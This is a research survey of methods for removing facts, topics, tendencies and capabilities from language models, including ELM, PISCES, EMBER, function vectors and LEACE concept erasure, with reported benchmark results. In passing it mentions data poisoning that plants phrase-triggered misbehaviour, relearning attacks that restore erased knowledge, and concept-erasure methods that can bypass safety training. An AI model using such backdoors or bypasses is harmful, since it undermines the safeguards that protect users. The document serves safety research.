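Gender is clearly an attribute, a birthday is a fact, and planning a synthesis is a capability. Developers also want to remove things that are harder to classify, such as knowledge of whole fictional worlds, abusive language, and the benefit a model gained from data it should never have had.

### Whole topics

A model that has read the Harry Potter novels has stored thousands of facts about them, but it can also continue a scene in their style or invent a plausible spell. Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, count only the facts. For them, a concept is an entity *e* together with every stored fact that mentions it:

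*U*(*e*) = all facts (*s*, *r*, *o*) in which *s* = *e* or *o* = *e*.

After unlearning, the model should not answer "Harry Potter" when asked who defeated Voldemort, or "Hogwarts" when asked where Harry studied. Yamashita and colleagues leave procedural knowledge, such as how to make a bomb, to future work.

On this definition, removing a topic means deleting many single facts, each of the same kind as a person's birthday. The difficulty is listing them all. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* that removing uranium this way would mean finding and editing every relation involving uranium that the model has learned.

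Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), a method from Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, needs no list because it uses the model itself to recognise the topic. The probability a model gives to a text depends on what comes before it. A technical passage about viruses is more probable after an opening that attributes the text to a bioweapons specialist than after one that attributes it to a novice. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly the model associates the passage with expertise. ELM applies this to each possible next word *x* after the text so far, *h*:

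*P*_new(*x* | *h*) ∝ *P*(*x* | *h*) × [*P*(*x* | *c*₊, *h*) / *P*(*x* | *c*₋, *h*)]^*η*,

where *c*₊ is the novice opening, *c*₋ is the specialist opening and *η* sets the strength.

Suppose only two words could come next, a technical term and a vague one, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. After the specialist opening the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and after the novice opening they are 0.2 and 0.8. With *η* = 1, the technical term gets 0.6 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.15 and the vague word gets 0.4 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.6. Dividing by their sum, 1.75, gives the technical term a probability of about 0.09.

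ELM then trains a small adapter in the early layers until the model produces these probabilities without either opening. A second loss preserves the original probabilities on a retain set. Smaller models also need training on fluent continuations, or they produce gibberish when the topic comes up.

ELM lowered Zephyr's WMDP biology score from 64.4% to 29.7%, where guessing gives 25%, and its MMLU score from 58.5% to 56.6%. RMU had similar scores, but its text on the hazardous topics was much less natural. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, was 24.8, compared with 10.9 for ELM. The biology score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 82.4% to 32.1% even without the fluency training. Knowledge of Harry Potter was harder to remove. Llama 2's score on multiple-choice questions about the novels fell from 66.4% to 38.3%.

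ELM trains a model to write like a novice, and novices differ from experts in style as well as knowledge. When Gandikota and colleagues asked an edited model about the genes of two virus families, its answer suggested that alphaviruses might be "alpha dominant", then said the subject sounded too dangerous to pursue. The guess looks like ignorance, but a model with no knowledge of the subject would probably not describe it as dangerous. They also report some damage to performance on neighbouring subjects, and text that is fluent but sometimes makes little sense.

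### Editing the features of a topic

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' own method, PISCES, changes the weights directly. The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum Σ *aᵢvᵢ*, where the vectors *vᵢ* are stored in the weights and *aᵢ* is the activation of neuron *i*. A single *vᵢ* often mixes several topics, so deleting it would damage all of them. PISCES therefore uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a weighted sum of features from a large dictionary:

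*vᵢ* ≈ Σ *m_f w_f*, summed over the features *f*.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues find the features for Harry Potter by checking which words each feature makes more likely, first automatically and then by hand. They look for the vectors *vᵢ* in which these features are strong, replace the weight *m_f* of each strong feature with a negative number, and put the altered vectors back into the model. Like LEACE, PISCES changes vectors along chosen directions, but the vectors it changes are part of the model's weights.

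The table gives averages over eleven topics, as percentages of the accuracy before the edit. "Similar topics" are subjects such as *The Lord of the Rings* when the target is Harry Potter. For the last column, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a version of Deeb and Roger's test, retraining each model on text about the erased topic that leaves out the answers to the test questions.

| Model and method | Erased topic | Similar topics | Erased topic after relearning |
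|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B), ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 2 (2B), RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 (2B), PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 103.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |

By this test, most of what ELM and RMU seemed to remove was still in the weights. PISCES did better, but half to two-thirds of the original accuracy still came back. Editing one fact after another worked poorly. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts together, lowered Gemma's accuracy on the topic to 16.1% of its original level but also cut accuracy on similar topics to 38%. PISCES depends on the autoencoder having a clear feature for the topic, and it did well on golf and baseball but badly on uranium.

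Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspected that some of the recovered knowledge survives in the token embeddings, the fixed vectors that the first layer receives. Their method, EMBER, breaks each embedding *eₜ* into features that small groups of words share, and identifies the features that belong mainly to words from passages about the topic. It then subtracts the topic's share:

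*eₜ* ← *eₜ* − *δ* Σ *Y_{i,t} zᵢ*, summed over the topic's features *i*,

where *zᵢ* is a feature, *Y_{i,t}* is its weight in the embedding of token *t*, and *δ* sets the strength. EMBER changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary.

Suslik and colleagues combined EMBER with several methods that edit the feed-forward layers, and tested them on multiple-choice questions about 18 topics. The unedited Llama 3.1 scored 84.4%. After relearning, the model scored 70% when it had been edited with RMU alone and 47% when EMBER was added. The best combination, EMBER with Suslik and colleagues' own feed-forward editor, scored 35% after relearning, compared with 25% for guessing. Embeddings therefore seem to hold a good part of what the other methods miss. But the embedding edit covers only English words, and Suslik and colleagues expect that it would not suppress the topic in other languages.

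Suslik and colleagues also asked each question in both open and multiple-choice formats. RMU lowered Gemma's score from 52.3% to 7.3% on open questions, but only from 73.3% to 43.4% on multiple-choice ones. PISCES did so poorly in the multiple-choice format that they left it out of their main comparison, reasoning that it is designed to suppress open-ended output. A model can evidently lose the ability to state a fact while still recognising it.

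A topic edit can also remove different things for different words. After the best combination had erased Harry Potter, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry, but it requested context when asked for the main character of Harry Potter. After the erasure of Valentine's Day, Llama described the scent of a rose normally and explained "romance" as a style of music. When asked to recommend a romantic film, a skill that requires no facts about Valentine's Day, it fell into a repetitive loop.

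These scores all come mainly from questions with known answers, so they measure access to facts. They do not show whether a model could still write a scene in the style of the novels, or apply the rules of Quidditch to a match that no book describes. A model that has lost the names and rules would probably do both badly, but only because it lacks the facts it needs.

### Tendencies

Almost any language model can produce an insult, and most developers only want it to do so less often. A tendency is how often a model behaves in a certain way. If *m* is 1 for an abusive answer and 0 for any other, the tendency is the average of *m* over the prompts that people ordinarily write. A capability depends instead on the most effective prompt anyone can find, so a model that never swears at its users may still be able to list swear words when asked.

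Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue that tendencies and knowledge need different removal methods. They tested this on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. An objective like RMU's, applied to toxic text, reduced the toxicity of the models' output by only 2% to 3%. They then trained a linear probe for toxicity at each of several layers, and fine-tuned the model with the loss

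*L*_forget = E[Σ (*hᵢ* · *wᵢ*)²], summed over the chosen layers *i*,

where *hᵢ* is the activation at the last token of a toxic text and *wᵢ* is the direction of that layer's probe. The loss is zero when every activation is at right angles to its probe's direction. This objective reduced toxicity by 6% to 24%. It needs a separate probe for each layer because the direction that encodes toxicity changes considerably from one layer to the next.

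The method's main idea comes from attribute erasure. It treats toxicity as a property that a probe can read from the activations, but its purpose is to change what the model writes.

The new objective brought modest gains. Atil and colleagues combine low toxicity and general knowledge into one score between 0 and 1, which the objective raised from 0.34 to 0.43 on Llama but by only 0.02 or 0.03 on the other three models. For dangerous knowledge, they used a variant of RMU that compares the directions of activations instead of the distances between them. It raised the corresponding score from 0.28 to 0.43 on Mistral but lowered it from 0.29 to 0.00 on Llama. The score is zero when general knowledge is no better than guessing, so the method apparently destroyed Llama's general knowledge.

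Atil and colleagues do not report testing the probe objective on dangerous knowledge, so their results do not show that the two targets need different methods. If the probe objective beat RMU there too, it might just be the better method. Its advantage over RMU could also come partly from acting on more layers, whatever the target. The probe objective updated nine layers in the main toxicity experiments, while RMU acts on a single layer. When Atil and colleagues applied the probe objective to only one or two layers of Llama, toxicity stayed close to its original level.

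They also cite evidence that preference training leaves a model's toxic directions in place and teaches it to bypass them. This would be a failure if the aim were to remove a capability, but it may satisfy a company that runs its own chatbot and only wants fewer insults.

### Capabilities that come from particular data

A derived capability is an ability that plausibly comes from training on the forget set and reaches beyond the examples in it. Yoon and colleagues introduce the idea with a company that trains a model on step-by-step mathematical solutions taken from another company's model without permission, and then has to remove them. The forget set is clear here, unlike in the chemistry case, and the developer could easily stop the model from reproducing the copied solutions. But the company used those solutions to make the model better at solving other problems, and that broader improvement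 is the derived capability.

Yoon and colleagues apply the original standard of unlearning, in a version that allows approximation. If *θ*′ is the unlearned model and *θ_R* a model retrained without the forget set, then

Dist(distribution of *θ*′, distribution of *θ_R*) ≤ *τ*,

for some stated measure of distance and some tolerance *τ*. The distance can compare the models' weights or their behaviour.

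Suppose the model solves 65% of new mathematics problems, and a model retrained without the stolen solutions would solve 40%. Unlearning should bring the score down to 40%. If the model refuses the copied problems but still solves 65% of new ones, the company keeps the full benefit of the stolen solutions. If the model solves no new problems, it has also lost what it learned from legitimate data. The target is therefore only part of a capability, and its size is the difference between the original model's score and the retrained model's.

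When no such comparison model is available, Yoon and colleagues suggest using the best substitute, such as a copy of the model saved before the disputed data was added. If the company added the solutions late in training, it could also return to that copy and repeat the later stages without them. If the solutions were in the training data from the start, no such copy exists.

Data poisoning raises the same problem. An attacker plants examples in the training data that make a model misbehave, for instance whenever a certain phrase appears. The aim is to remove the misbehaviour, whether or not the model can still recite those examples. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which existing methods often failed to do this, even though the forget set consisted of exactly the poisoned examples.

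They propose to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of an exactly specified forget set, and to use other names for other goals:

| Proposed term | What the method does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Machine unlearning | Matches a model retrained without the forget set | Retraining |
| Suppression | Makes chosen outputs less likely | Gradient ascent, NPO |
| Obfuscation | Makes activations on chosen inputs uninformative | RMU |
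| Knowledge editing | Replaces one answer with another | ROME |
| Refusal | Trains the model to decline or say it does not know | Preference training |
| Inference-time intervention | Changes the running system and leaves the weights alone | Output filters |

The categories overlap, and "suppression" is narrower here than in the wider sense, which also includes obfuscation and refusal.

Yoon and colleagues answer five objections. One is that making a model forget bomb-making is valuable and is naturally called unlearning. They agree that it is valuable, but reply that someone has to decide whether ordinary chemistry counts as part of bomb-making, while comparing the model with a retrained one requires no such decision. Another objection is that a model only needs to avoid revealing the information. They accept this when the goal is only to control outputs, but not when the law or a contract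 requires removing the data's influence.

One objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a large model. Yoon and colleagues reply that an unattainable standard can still define a goal, and that researchers should say what they use in its place. Another objection is that a retrained model may be a poor guide to what people want, because it may invent answers or still know a fact from other sources. Yoon and colleagues reply that preventing this is a matter of policy, separate from removing the data's influence. They would accept keeping "unlearning" as a general term and distinguishing "data unlearning" from "behaviour unlearning" if each term came with its own standard of evidence.

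This last concession makes the disagreement smaller than the paper's title suggests. The main point is that a low score on the forget set should not count as evidence that the data's influence is gone. But the proposed vocabulary has no accurate term for fully removing a capability. If the safety team removed synthesis planning from the weights completely, this would not be machine unlearning, because no forget set defines the target. "Suppression" and "obfuscation" would be misleading, since nothing would be left to suppress or obscure.

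### Skills that a vector can switch on

Adding one vector to a model's activations can make it translate or give antonyms, which suggests that a skill might be as easy to isolate as an attribute. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found such vectors by studying prompts that give examples of a task and then a new case, such as ten words with their antonyms followed by a new word.

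They first recorded the average output of each attention head on such prompts. Next, they shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. The head's effect is the resulting change in the probability of the right answer:

effect = *P*(answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − *P*(answer | shuffled prompt).

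In GPT-J, the task's function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the ten attention heads with the largest effects. The model was then given a single word without any examples, and the vector was added to the activations in an early-middle layer.

GPT-J's average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures include only words that the model gets right when given ten examples, so they measure only how much of an existing ability the vector can bring out.

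The vector selects the task, and the rest of the model performs it. One antonym vector produces different answers for different words, so it cannot contain the answers. It also has much less effect in late layers, presumably because too few layers remain to perform the task. Naming capitals is the clearest case. With the right vector, GPT-J gives the capital of a country 83.2% of the time, but only because the capitals are stored in its weights. Deleting the vector would leave the capitals there, and the vector could no longer produce correct answers if the capitals were deleted.

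Function vectors can also reveal abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Todd and colleagues wanted GPT-J to read a list of countries and name the capital of the last one. They took the vector for copying the last item, added the vector for naming the first country's capital, and subtracted the vector for copying the first item. This gave 60% accuracy, compared with 32% when the model saw ten examples of the task. A safety team that tested only prompts could therefore underestimate a model's abilities. The method does not always work. For translating the last word of a list into French, accuracy was 6% with the combined vector and 45% with the examples.

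Later work casts doubt on whether these vectors are the model's own way of selecting a task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares them with the difference in activations between a prompt that shows the task and a shuffled one. The vectors that worked were 77 times as large as the typical difference in a Qwen model that put verbs into the past tense, and 26 times as large in a Llama model that translated English into Spanish. Vectors scaled to the size of the typical difference did very little.

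For contrast, Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a hidden state in a puzzle. When they changed the activation that encodes the state, the model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another. This edit changed something the model goes on to use, whereas a function vector may push the model towards the right answers in some other way. The comparison covers only two combinations of model and task, which Shih and colleagues chose because function vectors worked well on them.

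Different sets of heads can also supply the vector. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) chooses ten heads in a small Gemma model by a different method from Todd and colleagues'. On one task, the two methods' sets of ten shared only two heads, yet the best vector from each set transferred the task equally well, scoring 0.40. Disabling one set of heads may therefore leave the model another way to start the task.

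The line between selecting a task and performing it is not entirely settled. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) points out that the earlier experiments do not by themselves distinguish a fixed signal for a task from an operation that depends on the input. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) raises the possibility that function vectors are part of executing a task while other vectors detect which task the prompt calls for, though it also considers that the others may only be a backup. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective function vectors appear mainly at the token just before the model has to answer, which is compatible with either role. Either way, a vector that is the same for every country cannot supply the name of each capital.

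### Separate kinds or points on a scale

The past tense, one of Todd and colleagues' tasks, is a good argument for placing targets on a scale. A model can form "walked" by a rule that also works for verbs it has never seen, but it has to store "went" as an exception. "Sang" and "rang" are in between, because they share a pattern that covers only a few verbs. There is no clear point where stored facts end and the skill begins. One could rank targets by how many new cases they help with. Knowing a birthday helps with none, the pattern behind "sang" with a few, the regular past tense with thousands, and synthesis planning with more molecules than anyone could list. Topics would be spread along the middle, and removal would become gradually harder as that number rose, much as Barez and colleagues' ranking suggests.

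The argument for separate kinds is that each has a different test for successful removal. The woman's birthday is gone if nobody can recover the date from the model, whereas the planning skill is gone only if no prompt makes the model succeed on new molecules. The two targets also differ in whether the model should still be able to use the removed information when a user supplies it. An applicant's gender does not fit on the scale, because the model could still infer it from a CV after losing every fact about particular people.

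Facts, topics and capabilities seem to form a scale of generality, while attributes lie outside it. Tendencies and derived capabilities differ from ordinary capabilities in other ways. A tendency depends on which prompts are counted, and a derived capability depends on which model is used for comparison. A single target can also combine several kinds. When GPT-J names a country's capital, it infers the task (an attribute of the input) from the prompt and retrieves the city (a stored fact). A developer who wants to remove this ability has to decide which of the two to remove.

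## Why erasing an attribute says little about removing a capability

A formula can erase gender from a model's activations, and a theorem guarantees that no linear probe will then find it. No comparable method exists for a skill such as synthesis planning. Someone who sees the first result might hope to get the second by feeding the formula a different label. Four premises suggest that this hope is mostly mistaken:

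1. Erasure guarantees only that a certain class of probes cannot read a label from activations drawn from a certain distribution.
2. A capability is a computation and not a label.
3. A model can carry out the computation even if no linear probe can read the label.
4. Later layers can recompute what an eraser removed at one layer from the information that remains.

If all four are true, a developer can erase an attribute perfectly and learn almost nothing about whether the model has lost a capability.

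### What the guarantee covers

The first premise follows from the definition of guardedness in *LEACE*, which is specific to a given set of probes, set of loss functions, and joint distribution of activations and labels. If any of these changes, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, small neural networks recover much of the information that linear erasure hides from linear probes.

An attribute erased on the data used to fit the eraser can also remain detectable on new data. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) reports tests on seven targets in three language models, with separate questions for fitting and testing. Erasure with LEACE reduced the balanced accuracy of newly trained linear probes from 0.893 to 0.663, still above the 0.5 expected from guessing between two classes. Removing a random direction left it at 0.893. The LEACE result is consistent with the theorem,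 since the eraser makes the class averages equal only on the data used to fit it. A capability extends to unseen tasks and to the most effective prompt anyone can find, and no sample of labelled text covers all of those.

### Skills that consist of passing on a label

The second premise holds for planning, because no single column of labels records everything a planner does. A label gives each text one value, such as "male" or "noun". A planner takes in a molecule, chooses a bond, recalls a reaction and then repeats these steps with the result.

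This argument is less convincing for simpler skills. To continue "The kids" with "walk" instead of "walks", a model has to do little more than identify the subject as plural and use that when it reaches the verb. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu et al., 2023) applied LEACE to this case. A single direction contained a large share of the models' information about verbal number, and erasing it left most other information intact. Changing the value along that direction could also control whether the models wrote a singular or a plural verb. The same control failed for grammatical gender in French.

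When a skill depends on a single attribute, erasing that attribute therefore nearly disables the skill, at least while the eraser is running. Nobody has found such an attribute for synthesis planning.

### Two random signs

A simple example proves the third premise. Let *a* and *b* be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2. Let the activation vector be *X* = (*a*, *b*) and the label *Z* = *ab*.

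| Label | Possible vectors | Average vector |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| −1 | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The two classes have the same average, so the LEACE formula leaves every vector unchanged. No linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, and logistic regression gives all four vectors a probability of 1/2. But multiplying the two numbers in a vector gives its label every time.

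"No better than chance" refers here to the loss. A hand-picked rule such as "answer +1 only if *a* + *b* is greater than 1" can still beat chance on accuracy, and this one classifies three of the four vectors correctly. This does not contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss and the score *a* + *b* still averages zero in both classes.

A neural network does not even need to multiply. Two ordinary units, each of which passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero, are enough:

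*ab* = max(0, *a* + *b*) + max(0, −*a* − *b*) − 1.

After this one layer, a linear probe can read the label perfectly.

Networks can also learn to use nonlinear information from real data. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, applied LEACE to photographs before training any network on them. The label was the class of object shown, such as a ship, so after the edit every class had the same average image. They then trained several kinds of network to recognise the classes. They measured difficulty by description length, which is the area under the curve of loss on new images against training set size. A larger number means slower learning. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, after standardising each pixel.

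| Network | Original images | Linear erasure | Quadratic erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feed-forward network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet, an early image network | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2, a modern image network | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2, a modern image network | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |

Linear erasure slowed learning and raised the final loss in every kind of network, and making the networks wider hardly changed this. The networks still learned to predict the erased label, so a network can acquire a skill even after an eraser has removed all the linear information about the right answer.

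Quadratic erasure also gives every class the same covariances, so predictors built from squares and products fail as well. It made learning much harder for the simple networks. In ConvNeXt and Swin, however, the loss fell suddenly after about 16 passes through the data and ended below the loss on the original images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. They attribute this to the method transforming each class differently, with each transformation leaving its own trace in more complex statistics. A flexible enough network can learn to recognise these traces, so an edit meant to remove the label adds information about it. A variant that transforms all classes the same way cannot backfire like this, but it often left the images easier to learn than linear erasure alone.

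These networks adapted their weights to the edited data. A language model with an eraser added after training cannot do that, so it will use nonlinear information only if its weights already do. There is some evidence that trained models do, including from *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026). The model in that study estimates a galaxy's redshift, a proxy for its distance, from its brightness and optionally an image. Images help most with galaxies that are spread out or dimmed by dust. Linear probes could read the amount of dust only weakly at any layer, yet a single attention head was necessary for most of the benefit from images, especially for the dustiest galaxies. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody knows what that head computes. *Inference Dynamics* (Jiang and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that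 a visual cue can become almost unreadable to a linear probe and still affect an image classifier's decision, for instance because later layers have already used it.

### Recomputing an erased attribute

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether an attribute returns after erasure. They used INLP to remove each word's part of speech from one layer of BERT, then trained new probes on every later layer. When BERT could see the word, removal from any of the first seven layers lowered the new probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 percentage points, while removal from a higher layer lowered it by 17 to 46 points.

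The result was different when BERT had to guess a hidden word. After part-of-speech information was removed from the second layer, probes on later layers were only 32.7% to 42.1% accurate, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common part of speech. This is probably because a visible word largely gives away its own part of speech, so later layers can work it out again, whereas they have to infer a hidden word's part of speech from the context. The fourth premise is therefore true in many cases but not all.

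Zhang and colleagues erased a galaxy's spatial extent from the output of the model's first block. One block later, a linear probe could predict it almost as well as without the erasure (*R*² of 0.909 versus 0.912, where 1 is perfect). But the erasure lowered the *R*² for redshift from 0.918 to 0.865, whereas a control edit lowered it only to 0.908. An attribute can therefore become readable again even if a skill damaged by the erasure does not fully recover.

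Models can also compensate when researchers disable a component instead of erasing an attribute. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model while it recalled facts. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer and made up for part of the loss, as if a backup had taken over. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation, based on tests in which four models judged statements true or false. They changed the signal from the one or two neurons that mattered most and measured how other parts of the model responded. Of the 81 parts they tested, 52 worked as counterweights, which push against the model's answer in proportion to that signal even in an undamaged model. When the signal weakens, the counterweights push back less, so the model can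 compensate without a backup switching on.

The fourth premise requires only that enough information remains and that later layers have the weights to use it. It doesn't depend on either explanation, though the dispute between them matters for understanding models.

An obvious countermeasure is to erase the attribute at every layer. *LEACE* introduces a procedure for this called concept scrubbing. It fits an eraser to the first layer's activations, applies it, runs the edited activations through the next layer, fits a new eraser to the result, and continues to the last layer. The order matters because each edit changes the activations of every later layer.

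A model can still recompute a label after scrubbing. In the example with two signs, the two units output (2, 0) or (0, 2) when the label is +1, and (0, 0) when it is −1. A linear probe can tell these apart, so the second eraser changes them to (1.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5). Both classes now have the average (0.5, 0.5), but the two numbers are equal only when the label is −1, so another layer could work out the label again. Each layer would need suitable weights for this, and ordinary training does little to encourage them.

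### An ability that scrubbing cripples

The best evidence against the whole argument comes from the first large test of scrubbing. *LEACE* scrubbed part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models, then measured their text-prediction loss in bits per byte. A loss of 0.69 means that the model gives each byte of the true text a probability of about 0.62 on average, and a loss of 1.73 corresponds to about 0.30. The third column shows the effect of erasing the same number of random directions at every layer, and the last column shows the loss of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

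| Model | No edit | Random erasure | Part of speech scrubbed | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing one attribute made LLaMA's predictions far worse, while random erasure had no effect. The scrubbed Pythia models did worse than a predictor that ignores context. Evidently, erasing an attribute can severely impair an ability that depends on it, even when the erasure removes only a few directions per layer.

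We can therefore conclude from the four premises only that a developer cannot tell from a failed probe what happened to a capability, not that erasure leaves capabilities unchanged. The developer has to measure the capability itself, as *LEACE* did by measuring the loss.

The experiment also shows why such damage is a poor way to remove a specific skill. Nearly everything a language model does depends on predicting text, so scrubbing damaged all of it. Some of the harm may also be unrelated to parts of speech. SAL, an older method that gives the same linear guarantee with a cruder edit, raised the loss of the smallest LLaMA to 3.24, and LEACE may cause some collateral damage too. Finally, the damage lasts only while the erasers are running.

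### What the output can depend on

A theorem from information theory seems to make the objection stronger. Suppose a model computes its output *Y* from the edited activations *r*(*X*) and from nothing else. The data-processing inequality then gives

*I*(*Y*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*r*(*X*); *Z*),

where *I* is mutual information. Processing can lose information about *Z* but cannot create it. If the eraser has removed everything about *Z*, the right-hand side is zero and the output cannot depend on *Z* in any way. A skill that needs *Z* must then fail, however clever the later layers are. *LEACE* uses this reasoning to explain why erasure should limit what a model can use.

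The reasoning is valid, but linear erasure does not make the right-hand side zero. What it brings to zero is a smaller quantity, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define for any class of predictors *V*:

*I*_V(*X* → *Z*) = *H*_V(*Z*) − *H*_V(*Z* | *X*).

*H*_V(*Z*) is the lowest expected loss that a predictor in *V* can reach without *X* as input, and *H*_V(*Z* | *X*) is the lowest with *X* as input. The difference between them equals ordinary mutual information if *V* contains every possible predictor, but it can be much smaller if *V* contains only linear ones. For the two signs, the difference is zero with linear predictors, although the mutual information is one bit.

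Processing can increase the information that a limited class of predictors can use. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In theory, it contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text, but a reader with limited computing power can't use that information until someone decrypts the message. Similarly, the layers after an eraser can make information about the erased attribute usable by a later linear readout.

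Even a perfect nonlinear eraser might fail if it edits each word's vector separately, as concept scrubbing does. For example, one word's vector might contain the sign *a* and another's the sign *b*, where the label is *ab*. Each sign is statistically independent of *ab*, so there would be nothing for the eraser to remove from either vector. Attention could then copy both signs into one vector, and the next layer could compute the label.

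### Which variable to erase

Even with a perfect eraser, a developer who wanted to remove synthesis planning would have to choose a variable *Z* to erase.

One candidate is the molecule's identity. No planner can find a route to a target it cannot identify, so the data-processing argument applies in full. But the assistant also needs the molecule's identity for legitimate chemistry, and erasing it could be drastic. With *k* classes, LEACE can remove up to *k* − 1 dimensions, and there are far more molecules than the few thousand dimensions of an activation vector. If the molecules' average vectors point in enough different directions, LEACE removes every dimension and replaces each vector with the overall average. The later layers would then receive the same vector for every molecule.

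Another attribute one could erase is whether the molecule is hazardous. Linearly erasing this yes-or-no label removes only one direction, so the model can still plan. The edit may also weaken the model's refusals, and Quirke and Belrose note that methods closely related to concept erasure can bypass safety training.

Completely erasing the hazard label can produce the result the safety team wants. Let *a* and *b* now record whether each of two chemical groups is present (+1) or absent (−1) in an imaginary molecule, which is hazardous if it contains exactly one of them. A perfect eraser could pass on *a* and withhold *b*, because *a* alone reveals nothing about the hazard. If the later layers then assumed that *b* equals *a*, they would identify every harmless molecule correctly and every hazardous one wrongly. The assistant would therefore plan only harmless syntheses.

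So the data-processing argument describes a possible but unlikely outcome. Complete erasure is still an open problem. Hazard also depends on molecular structure in far more complicated ways than in this example, so the eraser would in effect have to detect hazardous molecules itself, much like a filter placed in front of the model. Even then, the ability to plan would remain in the weights, and a user could perhaps supply the missing detail later in the prompt.

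A developer could also target a variable inside the planning process, such as the bond to break next. If a model represents this variable linearly, scrubbing it might damage planning as badly as scrubbing parts of speech damaged prediction, but the damage would extend to planning for harmless targets. To avoid that, the developer would need to separate the choices made for hazardous targets from the rest, which is harder the more their representations overlap.

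Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, calculate the cost of such a separation. Suppose a model represents feature A along one direction and feature B along another, and let *ρ* be the cosine of the angle between them. Projecting out B's direction leaves a share 1 − *ρ*² of A's squared length. With *ρ* = 0.9, that is only 19%. A slanted projection can remove B and keep A whole, but it must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least

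1/√(1 − *ρ*²),

which is about 2.3 in this case. If the two directions lie on the same line, no linear edit can remove one and keep the other.

Samanta and colleagues tested the extreme case in small networks that squeeze 16 features into four dimensions, with features A and B at opposite ends of one axis. Erasing B with LEACE reduced its detection to chance, from an AUC of 0.853 to 0.502, but more than doubled the error on A, from 0.020 to 0.044. These are toy networks, and nobody has measured the angles between harmless and hazardous planning in a language model. Both kinds of planning use nearly the same steps, so they are probably close together.

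### Tests on narrower concepts

*LEACE* calls for further experiments on "concepts much narrower than part-of-speech", with behavioural measures that show whether scrubbing changes a model in the expected way. Researchers have since run several, including the work on verbal number.

The closest match is a study of syntax, *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, in which Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained small networks to translate English sentences into Japanese. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam." In the test sentences, such phrases described indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat." The whole network translated 47.0% of the test sentences correctly. By switching off selected weights, they found a subnetwork that translated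 91.4% correctly.

They then scrubbed different amounts of syntax from this subnetwork. Scrubbing all the information about where phrases begin and end lowered its accuracy to almost zero. Scrubbing only the part about phrases attached to indirect objects, which a systematic solution would need for every test sentence, lowered accuracy much less, so the subnetwork could evidently reach many of the answers another way. The broader edit lowered accuracy at translating single words, which needs no syntax, only from 87.9% to 83.8%.

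In a second test, the phrases described the subject of the sentence. Erasing the information about phrases attached to direct objects then raised accuracy considerably, apparently because the subnetwork had relied too much on the pattern it saw in training. Erasing an attribute can thus destroy, weaken or improve a skill, and knowing that the erasure succeeded is not enough to predict which. The networks had only six layers and learned from artificial sentences, so large models may behave differently.

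*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test that used LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) from BERT, then checked on five tasks whether the damage was specific to the erased concept. Eight of the eleven checks succeeded.

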